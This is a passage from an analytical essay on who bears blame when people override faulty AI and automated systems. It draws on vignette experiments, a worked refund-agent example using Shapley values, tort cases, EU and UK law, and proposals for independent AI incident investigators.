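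The gap was just as large in a second study but smaller in later ones. It was 3.6 points when the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, and 10.7 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles. When the researchers repeated the newspaper-style study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap fell to 2.6 points. Based on the standard error, the true figure for that sample is between about 1 and 4 points. Both newspaper-style studies used the same kind of material, so the choice of participants probably explains most of the drop.

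Awad and Levine conclude that juries may be too lenient with carmakers when both drivers err, and that national regulation might have to compensate. The effect is consistent in direction, with 33 of the 40 demographic groups in the last study blaming the human more. But a gap of less than 3 points out of 100 is weak evidence for a prediction about juries.

An accident like TransAsia 235, in which a machine fault came first and a person then made things much worse, doesn't quite match either kind of story. In the bad intervention, the machine does nothing wrong before the human swerves, and in the missed intervention, the human never acts. The results suggest that people would mainly blame the captain who shut down the working engine, but they don't show how much the original fault would reduce that blame.

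### Drivers with little chance to react

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver has little chance to react. They divided 250 participants among five stories. In each, a car that has been driving itself for a long time meets a situation it cannot handle and tells the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, had briefly looked for a podcast or thought about dinner, or had been distracted for longer by news articles or a daydream.

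On a 100-point scale, participants held the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer. They recognized the effects of distraction, rating a distracted driver's awareness 31 points lower than an attentive driver's and judging the distracted driver less able to take over. But these ratings did not predict how much responsibility they assigned. They held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and judged daydreamers much like drivers who had chosen to read.

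The length of the distraction made no clear difference either, though the study tested this poorly. Its published table describes both the long and the short daydream as lasting "a few seconds".

Beckers and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility for a crash should not exceed their ability to prevent it. This rule is too simple for the driver who was reading the news, because he made himself unable to prevent the crash, as a drunk driver does. It is more convincing for the driver who was watching the road, as the car required, and still received far more blame than the car or its maker. Daydreaming is a harder case, because the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited suggest that nobody can watch an uneventful road attentively for hours. A carmaker that relies on drivers to do so should expect them to fail.

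### A control that nobody used

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people can blame a human more for an AI's mistake when an override control exists, even if nobody uses it. Dinerstein (2024) describes the experiments in *The Illusion of Control*. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035 that swerves into traffic and badly injures two people. Half learned that the car had no manual mode, and the other half that it had one but the owner had chosen to let the car drive.

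On seven-point scales, participants who read about a manual mode condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable. The pattern was the same for a surgical robot that killed a patient, an AI that missed a tumour and a stock-picking program that lost a widow's savings. Dinerstein does not report the size of these differences.

Participants still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the person, whereas those in Beckers and colleagues' study mostly blamed the driver. This is probably because Beckers's driver had agreed to supervise the car, while Arnestad's owner had bought one that was supposed to need no supervision.

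In a further experiment, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injures a child. If the car had a manual mode, they saw the owner as more of a cause and more readily imagined the owner preventing the accident, even when told that the AI was less likely to err than a human. Their reasoning is weak when the AI is the safer driver, because letting it drive is the careful choice. It would be sounder if the owner had seen the car begin to swerve and had time to take the wheel.

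A manufacturer could therefore shift blame to its customers by adding a button they have no time to press. The mere presence of an override control is poor evidence that the operator could have prevented the harm. The crew that landed in Jakarta showed that Boeing's cut-out switches worked, but judging the other crews also requires knowing how hard it was to recognise the problem and use the switches in time.

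### Doctors who reject the machine's advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults a malpractice case in which an AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356 in the analysis.

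Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with 1,202 Americans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). A higher score means a more reasonable decision and so less risk of liability.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | Score in 2020 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
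| Non-standard | Accepts | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Non-standard | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard | Rejects | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, doctors who went against the AI scored 1.22 points less than doctors who gave the same dose on its advice, whichever dose that was. The doctor who rejected standard advice scored 1.90 points (1.14 standard deviations) less than the one who accepted it, but that difference overstates the penalty for overriding the AI, because the doctor who rejected the advice also gave five times the normal dose. In 2023 the same-dose penalty was only 0.42 points. It may have been smaller because people had become less impressed by medical AI, or because the two survey companies reached different kinds of people.

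Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Like people without medical training, these doctors rated a colleague who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it. The gap was 0.72 points, almost the same as among the Americans in 2023.

Radiologists face a similar risk when they disagree with an AI. In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient, according to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

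Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed, only a third sided with the patient after learning what share of the scans it cleared were abnormal. Error rates matter just as much when a person dismisses an alarm. If 19 of every 20 scans an AI flags are normal, a radiologist who examines a flagged scan and finds nothing is usually right, but a jury that sees only the one abnormal case may think the warning was obvious.

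Researchers at Penn State and two other universities published a related experiment in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the scenario, in which a radiologist misses a brain bleed that the AI has flagged and the patient then receives a drug that makes the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist reads it both before and after seeing the result. Nearly 75 per cent of the mock jurors found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53 per cent after the double reading.

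The second reading did not help this patient, since the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion and the injury was the same. The jurors may still have had a good reason to treat the case differently, because a doctor who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's answer has probably taken more care, and a court judging negligence has to consider care as well as the result.

### When people blame the machine more

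People sometimes blame machines more than humans for the same mistakes. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read six stories about a crash caused by a single driver, human or machine, and blamed the machine more in both simple and complex situations. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports the same bias in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where the human driver could more easily have foreseen the incident, people blamed the human more.

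In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied humans and machines that acted independently of each other. In the first two studies, participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and treated humans and machines alike. Leniency towards machines therefore seems to depend on the human and machine sharing a task, and perhaps on one having to supervise the other. None of these experiments involves a case like Grigorev's, in which he could interrupt the AI agent that deleted his database but did not see every step it took.

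### When more blame is fair

Vignettes measure what people think after reading a few sentences of undisputed facts. Participants in Awad and Levine's study know that the pedestrian would have lived if the human had not swerved, but investigators can seldom be that sure about a real override. The studies therefore cannot test whether agencies such as the BEA and the NTSB blame operators too much. The participants' task is closer to a juror's, but jurors hear experts and argue with one another, and the jury that assigned Tesla a third of the fault had heard far more about the driver than any vignette contains.

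The stories in these experiments also nearly always end in harm. Researchers need an injury in the story to ask about liability, but without a version in which the same decision turns out well, they cannot measure how much of the blame comes from hindsight.

People who blame the human more than the machine may be right. A supervisor's only job is to correct the machine, and the Uber operator in Tempe failed at it by looking at her phone. Someone who knows the danger, has time to act and has a working control deserves more blame than someone who lacks any of these. By that standard, the captain of TransAsia 235 deserves part of the blame, though his airline does too.

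That argument does not fully justify the ratings in Awad and Levine's first study. If participants assigned the extra blame for failing as a supervisor, they should have blamed the machine more when it was the supervisor, but they still blamed the human more. They may have thought a machine could not be guilty, but that is hard to reconcile with the 84 points of blame they gave the machine that swerved into a pedestrian. Their judgements look inconsistent, although the much smaller gap in the national sample suggests that the inconsistency may not matter much in practice.

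The biggest omission is what the operator knew. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) used a mushroom-picking game and found that blame depended on whether people thought someone had the duty and the ability to prevent the harm. This suggests that people might excuse the operators at Three Mile Island, whose gauges and training misled them. But participants in the research by Beckers and colleagues blamed drivers even though they recognised that the drivers were less able to act, so people might blame the operators too.

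An experiment could test whether people misplace blame by describing a robotaxi that stops safely and a remote operator who then drives it into a post. Half the participants would learn that the post was clearly visible on the operator's screen, and half that the camera could not capture it. If both groups blamed the operator equally, that would be much better evidence of misplaced blame than a high blame rating for the operator by itself.

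## Assigning responsibility for an AI incident: a worked example and the law

The case below is invented, and so are its numbers, which avoids any guesswork about what would have happened without the override.

An online shop uses an AI agent to pay refunds. One morning the agent's payment record loses 20 old entries, each for a refund of 50 dollars. The agent treats those refunds as unpaid and pays them again, so this fault (F) costs 1,000 dollars. The agent then has nothing left to pay.

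The override (O) occurs when an operator notices the duplicates and restores the payment record from a backup. The backup is a month old, but the screen shows that morning's date because that is when somebody copied it to a new disk. This misleading display (D) hides what the restore button will do. The old record contains the 20 lost entries but none of the 3,980 refunds paid since. The agent pays all of those again, and the loss reaches 200,000 dollars.

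| What was present | Loss in dollars |
|---|---|
| No fault | 0 |
| F alone | 1,000 |
| F and D | 1,000 |
| F and O | 1,000 |
| F, D and O | 200,000 |

If the screen had shown the right date, the operator would have picked a newer backup and added nothing to the loss. O here means the operator's response to duplicates, so without the fault it causes no loss.

### Dividing the loss

The simplest rule attributes all losses after the last act to that act. Here, it attributes 199,000 dollars to the operator and 1,000 to the fault. This follows the order of events, but it doesn't account for the earlier error: the operator's click was so expensive only because the screen was already wrong.

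The counterfactual test does not divide the loss either. Removing the override would have saved 199,000 dollars, as would correcting the display, and preventing the fault would have saved 200,000. These savings total 598,000 dollars, almost three times the actual loss.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method that avoids this problem, originally for sharing the proceeds of joint work. To find a factor's *Shapley value*, the analyst adds the factors one at a time, notes how much that factor adds to the loss, and averages that amount over every possible order.

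If the analyst treats the display as fixed background, only F and O count. If F comes first, it adds 1,000 dollars and O then adds 199,000. If O comes first, it adds nothing and F then adds 200,000. F's average is (1,000 + 200,000) ÷ 2, or 100,500 dollars, and O's is 99,500.

If the analyst counts the display as a third factor, there are six orders.

| Order | F adds | D adds | O adds |
|---|---|---|---|
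| F, D, O | 1,000 | 0 | 199,000 |
| F, O, D | 1,000 | 199,000 | 0 |
| D, F, O | 1,000 | 0 | 199,000 |
| O, F, D | 1,000 | 199,000 | 0 |
| D, O, F | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| O, D, F | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 67,333 | 66,333 | 66,333 |

A quicker way to calculate the shares is to split the total according to which factors each part required. The first 1,000 dollars required only the fault, so F accounts for all of it. The other 199,000 dollars required all three factors, so each accounts for a third.

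In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2022) apply this method to injuries that one wrongdoer causes and another aggravates. They argue that nobody should pay less than the damage they would have caused alone, or more than the damage their participation added. If the display is treated as background, those limits allow the operator's share to be anything from zero to 199,000 dollars. Blaming the last act puts the share at the top of that range, and the Shapley value puts it at the midpoint.

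A court can move away from the midpoint by weighting the parties. In the English case *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), a bank employee stumbled on the bank's forecourt and injured her knee, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall alone, which the bank had to bear. It divided the remaining £112,008, assigning 25 per cent to the bank and 75 per cent to the hospital. Ferey and Dehez point out that the result is exactly a weighted Shapley value. The same weights would assign $50,750 to the refund agent's fault and $149,250 to the operator. But the judges could not have calculated the weights. They chose them because they thought the hospital was much more responsible for the amputation.

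### Who chooses the factors

Counting the display as a factor reduced the operator's share by a third, although the operator had done nothing different. If the shop had also skipped a test that would have revealed the wrong date, the large loss would have depended on four factors, and the operator's share would have fallen again, to 49,750 dollars.

The shares also depend on how the analyst groups the participants. Suppose one software vendor built both the agent and the restore screen. Shapley's rule allows the analyst either to add the shares for F and D, which gives the vendor 133,667 dollars, or to treat the vendor as a single participant, which gives it 100,500 dollars.

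Other methods besides Shapley values have this problem. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that a model with no variable for smoking can never show that smoking caused a cancer. He considers it an advantage that his definition moves the argument to which model describes the world better. That is fair, but each party to a dispute benefits from a different list of factors. An operator's lawyer would add every missed test, and a vendor's lawyer would call the screen a background condition. An investigator should therefore explain why each factor is on the list and show how the shares change without it.

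A standard checklist makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient factor. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of systems with human oversight into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures. The example includes failures of the machine, the interface and the person. An analyst using this list would also have to examine the workflow, for example by asking whether the shop let one person restore a payment record alone.

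### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* instead defines a factor's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner already matters, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

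The large refund loss resembles the 6–5 election because it would not have happened if any one of F, D or O had been absent. So k is zero and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees add up to 3 rather than 1, so they cannot be used as shares of the cost. They do show that the presence of two other causes did not by itself make any of the three a minor contributor.

The measure can also give an odd result. Suppose a colleague would have restored the same backup a minute later if the operator had not. The loss now depends on the operator only after one change, which is removing the colleague. The operator's degree of responsibility therefore falls to 1/2, even though a colleague's equal carelessness is a poor excuse for the operator's own.

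Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of *blame* as, roughly, their average degree of responsibility across the situations they knew, or should have known, were possible. If 2 in every 100 backups with a date like this one were really out of date, the operator's blame would be about 0.02. If a training course had warned that half of such backups were out of date, the operator's blame would be about 0.5. The operator's causal share would be the same in both cases. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter to moral judgement.

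In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that Shapley values tend to put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task. Their own rules take into account what each party ought to know, and cover systems where an AI decides easy cases and flags hard ones for a person. If a person working alone would have avoided a bad outcome, responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed the flagging. If the AI flagged the case and the person still got it wrong, responsibility falls on the person.

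The rule seems right for a doctor who misreads a clear scan, but it works badly for overrides. The Waymo in Austin flagged the school bus and a remote agent answered wrongly, so the rule would probably blame the agent without considering the wording of the car's question. It also doesn't account for a screen that misleads the person making the decision.

American courts often judge carelessness by a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose the vendor could have corrected the date for 2,000 dollars, and there was a 2 per cent chance that the date would mislead somebody into a 199,000-dollar loss. The expected loss was 3,980 dollars, so the vendor should have corrected the date. The operator could have opened and checked the backup for perhaps 10 dollars' worth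 of time, which makes the operator look even more careless, although only somebody with a reason to doubt the date could have made that calculation.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that developers can usually prevent such harm more cheaply than all their users combined. If 1,000 customers each spent 10 dollars on a check, the checks would together cost five times as much as the vendor's repair.

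### Did the override break the chain?

If the shop sued the vendor, a court would probably start with their contract, which might cap the vendor's liability or exclude this kind of loss. The shop would usually also be responsible for its own employee's mistake. The vendor would probably also argue that the override was an intervening cause, so it owes at most 1,000 dollars.

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem, in which a doctor treats somebody injured in an accident and makes the injury worse. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, explains that foreseeable medical treatment or rescue does not automatically break the chain of causation, even if it is negligent. In *Webb* the Court of Appeal held that the hospital's bad advice had not broken the chain, partly because medical treatment was a plainly foreseeable result of the fall.

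English judges have no fixed test for how bad a later act must be to break the chain of causation. In *Jenkinson v Hertfordshire County Council* (Baker, 2023), a man broke his ankle in an uncovered manhole and then had surgery that the council called negligent. A lower judge had refused to let the council argue that the surgery broke the chain, because he thought only grossly negligent treatment could do so. Baker found no such rule and allowed the argument to go to trial, without predicting whether it would succeed. The four questions he quoted from a leading textbook can be applied to the refund case.

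| Question | Refund case |
|---|---|
| Did the later act reduce the original wrong to mere history? | No. The lost entries were the reason for the restore |
| Was it deliberate or wholly unreasonable? | The operator chose to restore, but had no obvious reason to doubt the date |
| Was it foreseeable? | Yes. The vendor built the button for this purpose |
| Was it wholly independent of the original wrongdoer? | No. The operator relied on the vendor's screen |

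The chain of causation therefore probably holds, for much the same reason that the Paris appeal court gave in the Air France 447 case. It would be weaker if the screen had shown the true date and the operator had clicked through a warning. In a case described in Kennedys' *Court holds amputation not related to accident at work*, a judge found an injured worker's own conduct so unreasonable, or so overwhelming in its effect, that it broke the chain between the accident and a later amputation.

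Even if the chain of causation is unbroken, the vendor may not have to pay all the damages. In *Webb*, the bank remained liable for the amputation but recovered most of the damages for it from the hospital.

### Mistakes in an emergency

The law is more lenient towards people who had no time to think. In 1878 the paddle steamer *Princess Alice* turned across the bows of another steamer, the *Bywell Castle*, on the Thames. Just before they collided, the *Bywell Castle* turned the wrong way. *Manoeuvring in the Agony of the Moment* (Crosbie, 2008) quotes both courts that heard the case.

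The trial judge blamed both ships. His nautical advisers thought that without the wrong turn the *Princess Alice* would not have sunk and the people aboard would probably have survived. The Court of Appeal blamed the *Princess Alice* alone. Its advisers agreed that the turn was wrong but thought it had made no appreciable difference to the collision.

That was enough to decide the appeal, but Lord Justice James added that those who put another ship in extreme peril cannot then complain that its crew reacted badly. "You have no right to expect men to do something more than ordinary men," he said. Later courts have treated this as a rule, although it was only an extra reason in the original case. The two sets of advisers disagreed about whether the same turn sank the ship, which shows how uncertain an estimate of the harm from an override can be.

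The rule suits a pilot whose instruments fail at night much better than it suits the refund operator, who faced a loss of 1,000 dollars and an agent that had already stopped. The operator could have waited, so this was not an emergency. The answer would change if the screen had wrongly shown losses climbing by thousands of dollars a minute, because the vendor would then have created the apparent emergency. The remote operators who drove stopped Tesla robotaxis into fixed objects would also find the rule difficult to use, because they too could have waited unless the car was blocking something urgent.

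### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with human oversight and its failures, but only for *high-risk* systems. This category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, along with AI in certain regulated products. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that a public authority used to grant or reclaim benefits could be, so suppose the same events happened with that agent.

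Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it "in a safe state". A restore screen with a false date would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Sending an untrained clerk to restore the record could breach the oversight duty even if the screen had been accurate.

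Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, and to investigate. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A vendor that corrected the date on the screen before reporting could therefore break this rule. The Act counts an incident as serious if the system led to serious harm "directly or indirectly", so a human act between the fault and the harm does not automatically remove the duty to report. Serious harm means such things as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Wrongly stopping claimants' benefits might qualify even if paying them twice does not.

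The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk duties. Articles 14 and 26 apply from December 2027 to uses such as benefits, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which applied from 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet because it depends on the postponed rules that define which systems are high-risk.

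Htin complains that such laws require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. This is only partly fair to the AI Act, since Article 14 mentions the interface and Article 26 mentions training. But neither article sets out how much time or information a person needs before an override counts as meaningful. Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 14 for treating human oversight as one simple arrangement, when a person who can only stop a system and a person who answers its queries throughout need different screens and fail in different ways. They also find that involving people more closely makes a system easier to explain but makes it harder to tell afterwards who was responsible for the result.

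### The EU Product Liability Directive

A breach of the AI Act can lead to fines but does not by itself entitle a victim to compensation. Some claims for compensation are covered by Directive 2024/2853 on defective products, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless.

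The online shop could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses.

Suppose instead that an agent controls the hot water in a block of flats. A small fault makes the water lukewarm, and the landlord's engineer restores old settings because a screen shows the wrong date for them. The water then scalds a tenant. If the software was defective, then under Article 13 the engineer's part in the accident does not reduce the compensation the software's manufacturer owes the tenant. The manufacturer would have to pay in full and could then try to recover part of the money from the landlord under national law. If the tenant had carelessly restored the settings, a court could reduce the compensation or refuse it.

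In the Tesla case in Florida, by contrast, the company did not have to pay the driver's 67 per cent share of the compensatory damages. Under the directive, if the car was defective, the driver's fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the couple he hit.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps with evidence. A court must presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it too difficult to explain and the claimant shows that it is likely. Htin mentions only the first of these conditions. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. In the scalding case, the wrong date on the screen would probably be enough to show that the link is likely, if somebody had kept a record of the screen.

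### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 decides in advance who is driving. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*, generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. If the car needs the person to take over, it must issue a *transition demand* and allow time to respond. The protection ends when that time runs out or the person takes control. Where nobody in the car is responsible for taking over, a licensed company must oversee the journey.

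The Act does not apply to a refund agent, but a similar event could happen in a car. Suppose the car has a small sensor fault, a screen misleads the user-in-charge about what is ahead, and the person takes the wheel, swerves and hits a barrier. The Act protects the person from responsibility for the driving before the takeover, but not for the swerve. Under ordinary driving law, a court would compare the swerve with what a careful and competent driver would have done, taking the misleading screen into account. The Act is therefore more lenient than public opinion towards a user who fails to notice a fault, but much less lenient towards one who responds to it badly.

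An injured pedestrian has an easier route to compensation. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer must compensate people hurt when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then pursue whoever was at fault. If the driver had taken over before the accident, the claim is an ordinary one against the driver. Whether the car was still driving itself could therefore matter to the insurer and the driver, who would need a precise record of when the driver took over. As of 2025, the government aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

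### The records an investigator needs

All of these rules depend on evidence that a company may not have kept. For the refund case, an investigator would need the following.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| System state before and after each change | Which payments the agent believed it had made |
| What the operator saw | That the screen gave the wrong date |
| Options offered | Whether other backups, a preview or a stop button were available |
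| Timing | How long the operator had, and which payments followed the restore |
| Training and instructions | Whether the operator should have doubted the date |
| A replay without the override | What the fault would have cost by itself |

An ordinary log would probably contain the backup's true date, because the computer had stored it. An investigator reading the log a month later might conclude that the operator had ignored the date. To show what the operator saw, the company has to save an image of the screen or enough information to rebuild it exactly. On Air France 447, the flight recorder did not store the speed displayed to the co-pilot who was flying.

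Timing is easier to save but may never become public, as with the rollback at Knight Capital.

### Replaying a language model

Replaying ordinary software with the same data usually produces the same result, but an agent built on a language model is less predictable. The model produces text in small pieces, usually choosing each one at random from several likely candidates. Saving the random numbers helps, but tiny rounding differences between computers can still change the choice when candidates are close. One different word can lead to a different command, which changes everything the agent sees next. If an agent makes 50 choices and repeats each with 99 per cent probability, it will repeat all of them in only about 61 per cent of replays.

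The investigator also needs the original model, which its maker may have withdrawn, and a simulated bank so that the replay doesn't pay out real money.

A single replay therefore cannot show what would have happened without the override. An investigator would have to run many replays and report how often each result occurred. Suppose 100 replays of the refund case without the restore produce these losses.

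| Loss in dollars | Replays |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 8 |
| 150,000 | 2 |

The average is 4,140 dollars. If we use that figure instead of 1,000, with the display as background, the fault's Shapley share rises slightly to 102,070 dollars and the operator's falls to 97,930. Calling the fault minor now means that it would usually have cost very little, although it might occasionally have cost nearly as much as the override did. The 2 per cent is uncertain, since two bad results in 100 replays are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent.

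*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this kind of uncertainty and contrasts its approach with an earlier use of Shapley values that assumed fixed outcomes.

The replays should begin just before the operator acted, with everything the agent had done left in place. If they began at the start of the day, the record might never lose its entries in some runs, so the replays would be testing a different question. Schölkopf and Jin's definition of a counterfactual similarly requires chance events to stay consistent with what people observed.

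Replaying the case with the override would also be a useful check on hindsight bias. If restoring the old backup led to a large loss in only 5 of 100 runs, because the agent usually detected that its record was out of date, then the operator made a mistake but was also unlucky that it led to a large loss.

### An independent investigator for AI

Much of the public evidence about recent AI incidents comes from the companies involved. xAI investigated Grok, OpenAI investigated GPT-4o, and Amazon disputed its employees' accounts of Kiro. An independent investigator could demand the logs, run the replays and publish a report without deciding who should pay.

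The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board along these lines in 2016, modeled on the NTSB. Britain has adopted the idea for self-driving vehicles. Its Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability.

Htin proposes a less ambitious measure, a central database to which deployers would have to report major failures and perhaps near misses. This could reveal that several shops had restored the wrong backup, which no single investigation would show. But a deployer that thought its employee had simply picked the wrong file would probably report an operator error, so someone independent would still have to examine the screen.

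The main objection to a general AI investigator is that there would be too many incidents to investigate. The NTSB investigates relatively few airline crashes, while software fails constantly and almost any program may soon contain an AI model. An investigator that took every complaint would accomplish little. A workable one would need a threshold, such as deaths, very large losses or a new type of failure. It would also need to sample smaller incidents and successful overrides to learn what normally happens.

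A new agency would also need expertise in many fields, because a hospital accident and a trading accident may involve the same language model but have little else in common. Existing agencies can already investigate some AI incidents, as the NTSB is doing with Waymo. It would probably be more practical to give them AI specialists and the power to preserve models and logs, and to create a small separate body for incidents that no existing agency covers. That body would handle the refund case, if it was serious enough to investigate.

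Any such body would also need the power to compel evidence and legal protection against the dismissal of its members. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 to study major computer security failures, could not compel evidence and included members from technology companies. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were examining a major hacking campaign against American telephone companies. A body investigating AI incidents that was set up in the same way could also lose its members, and companies could refuse to hand over their logs.
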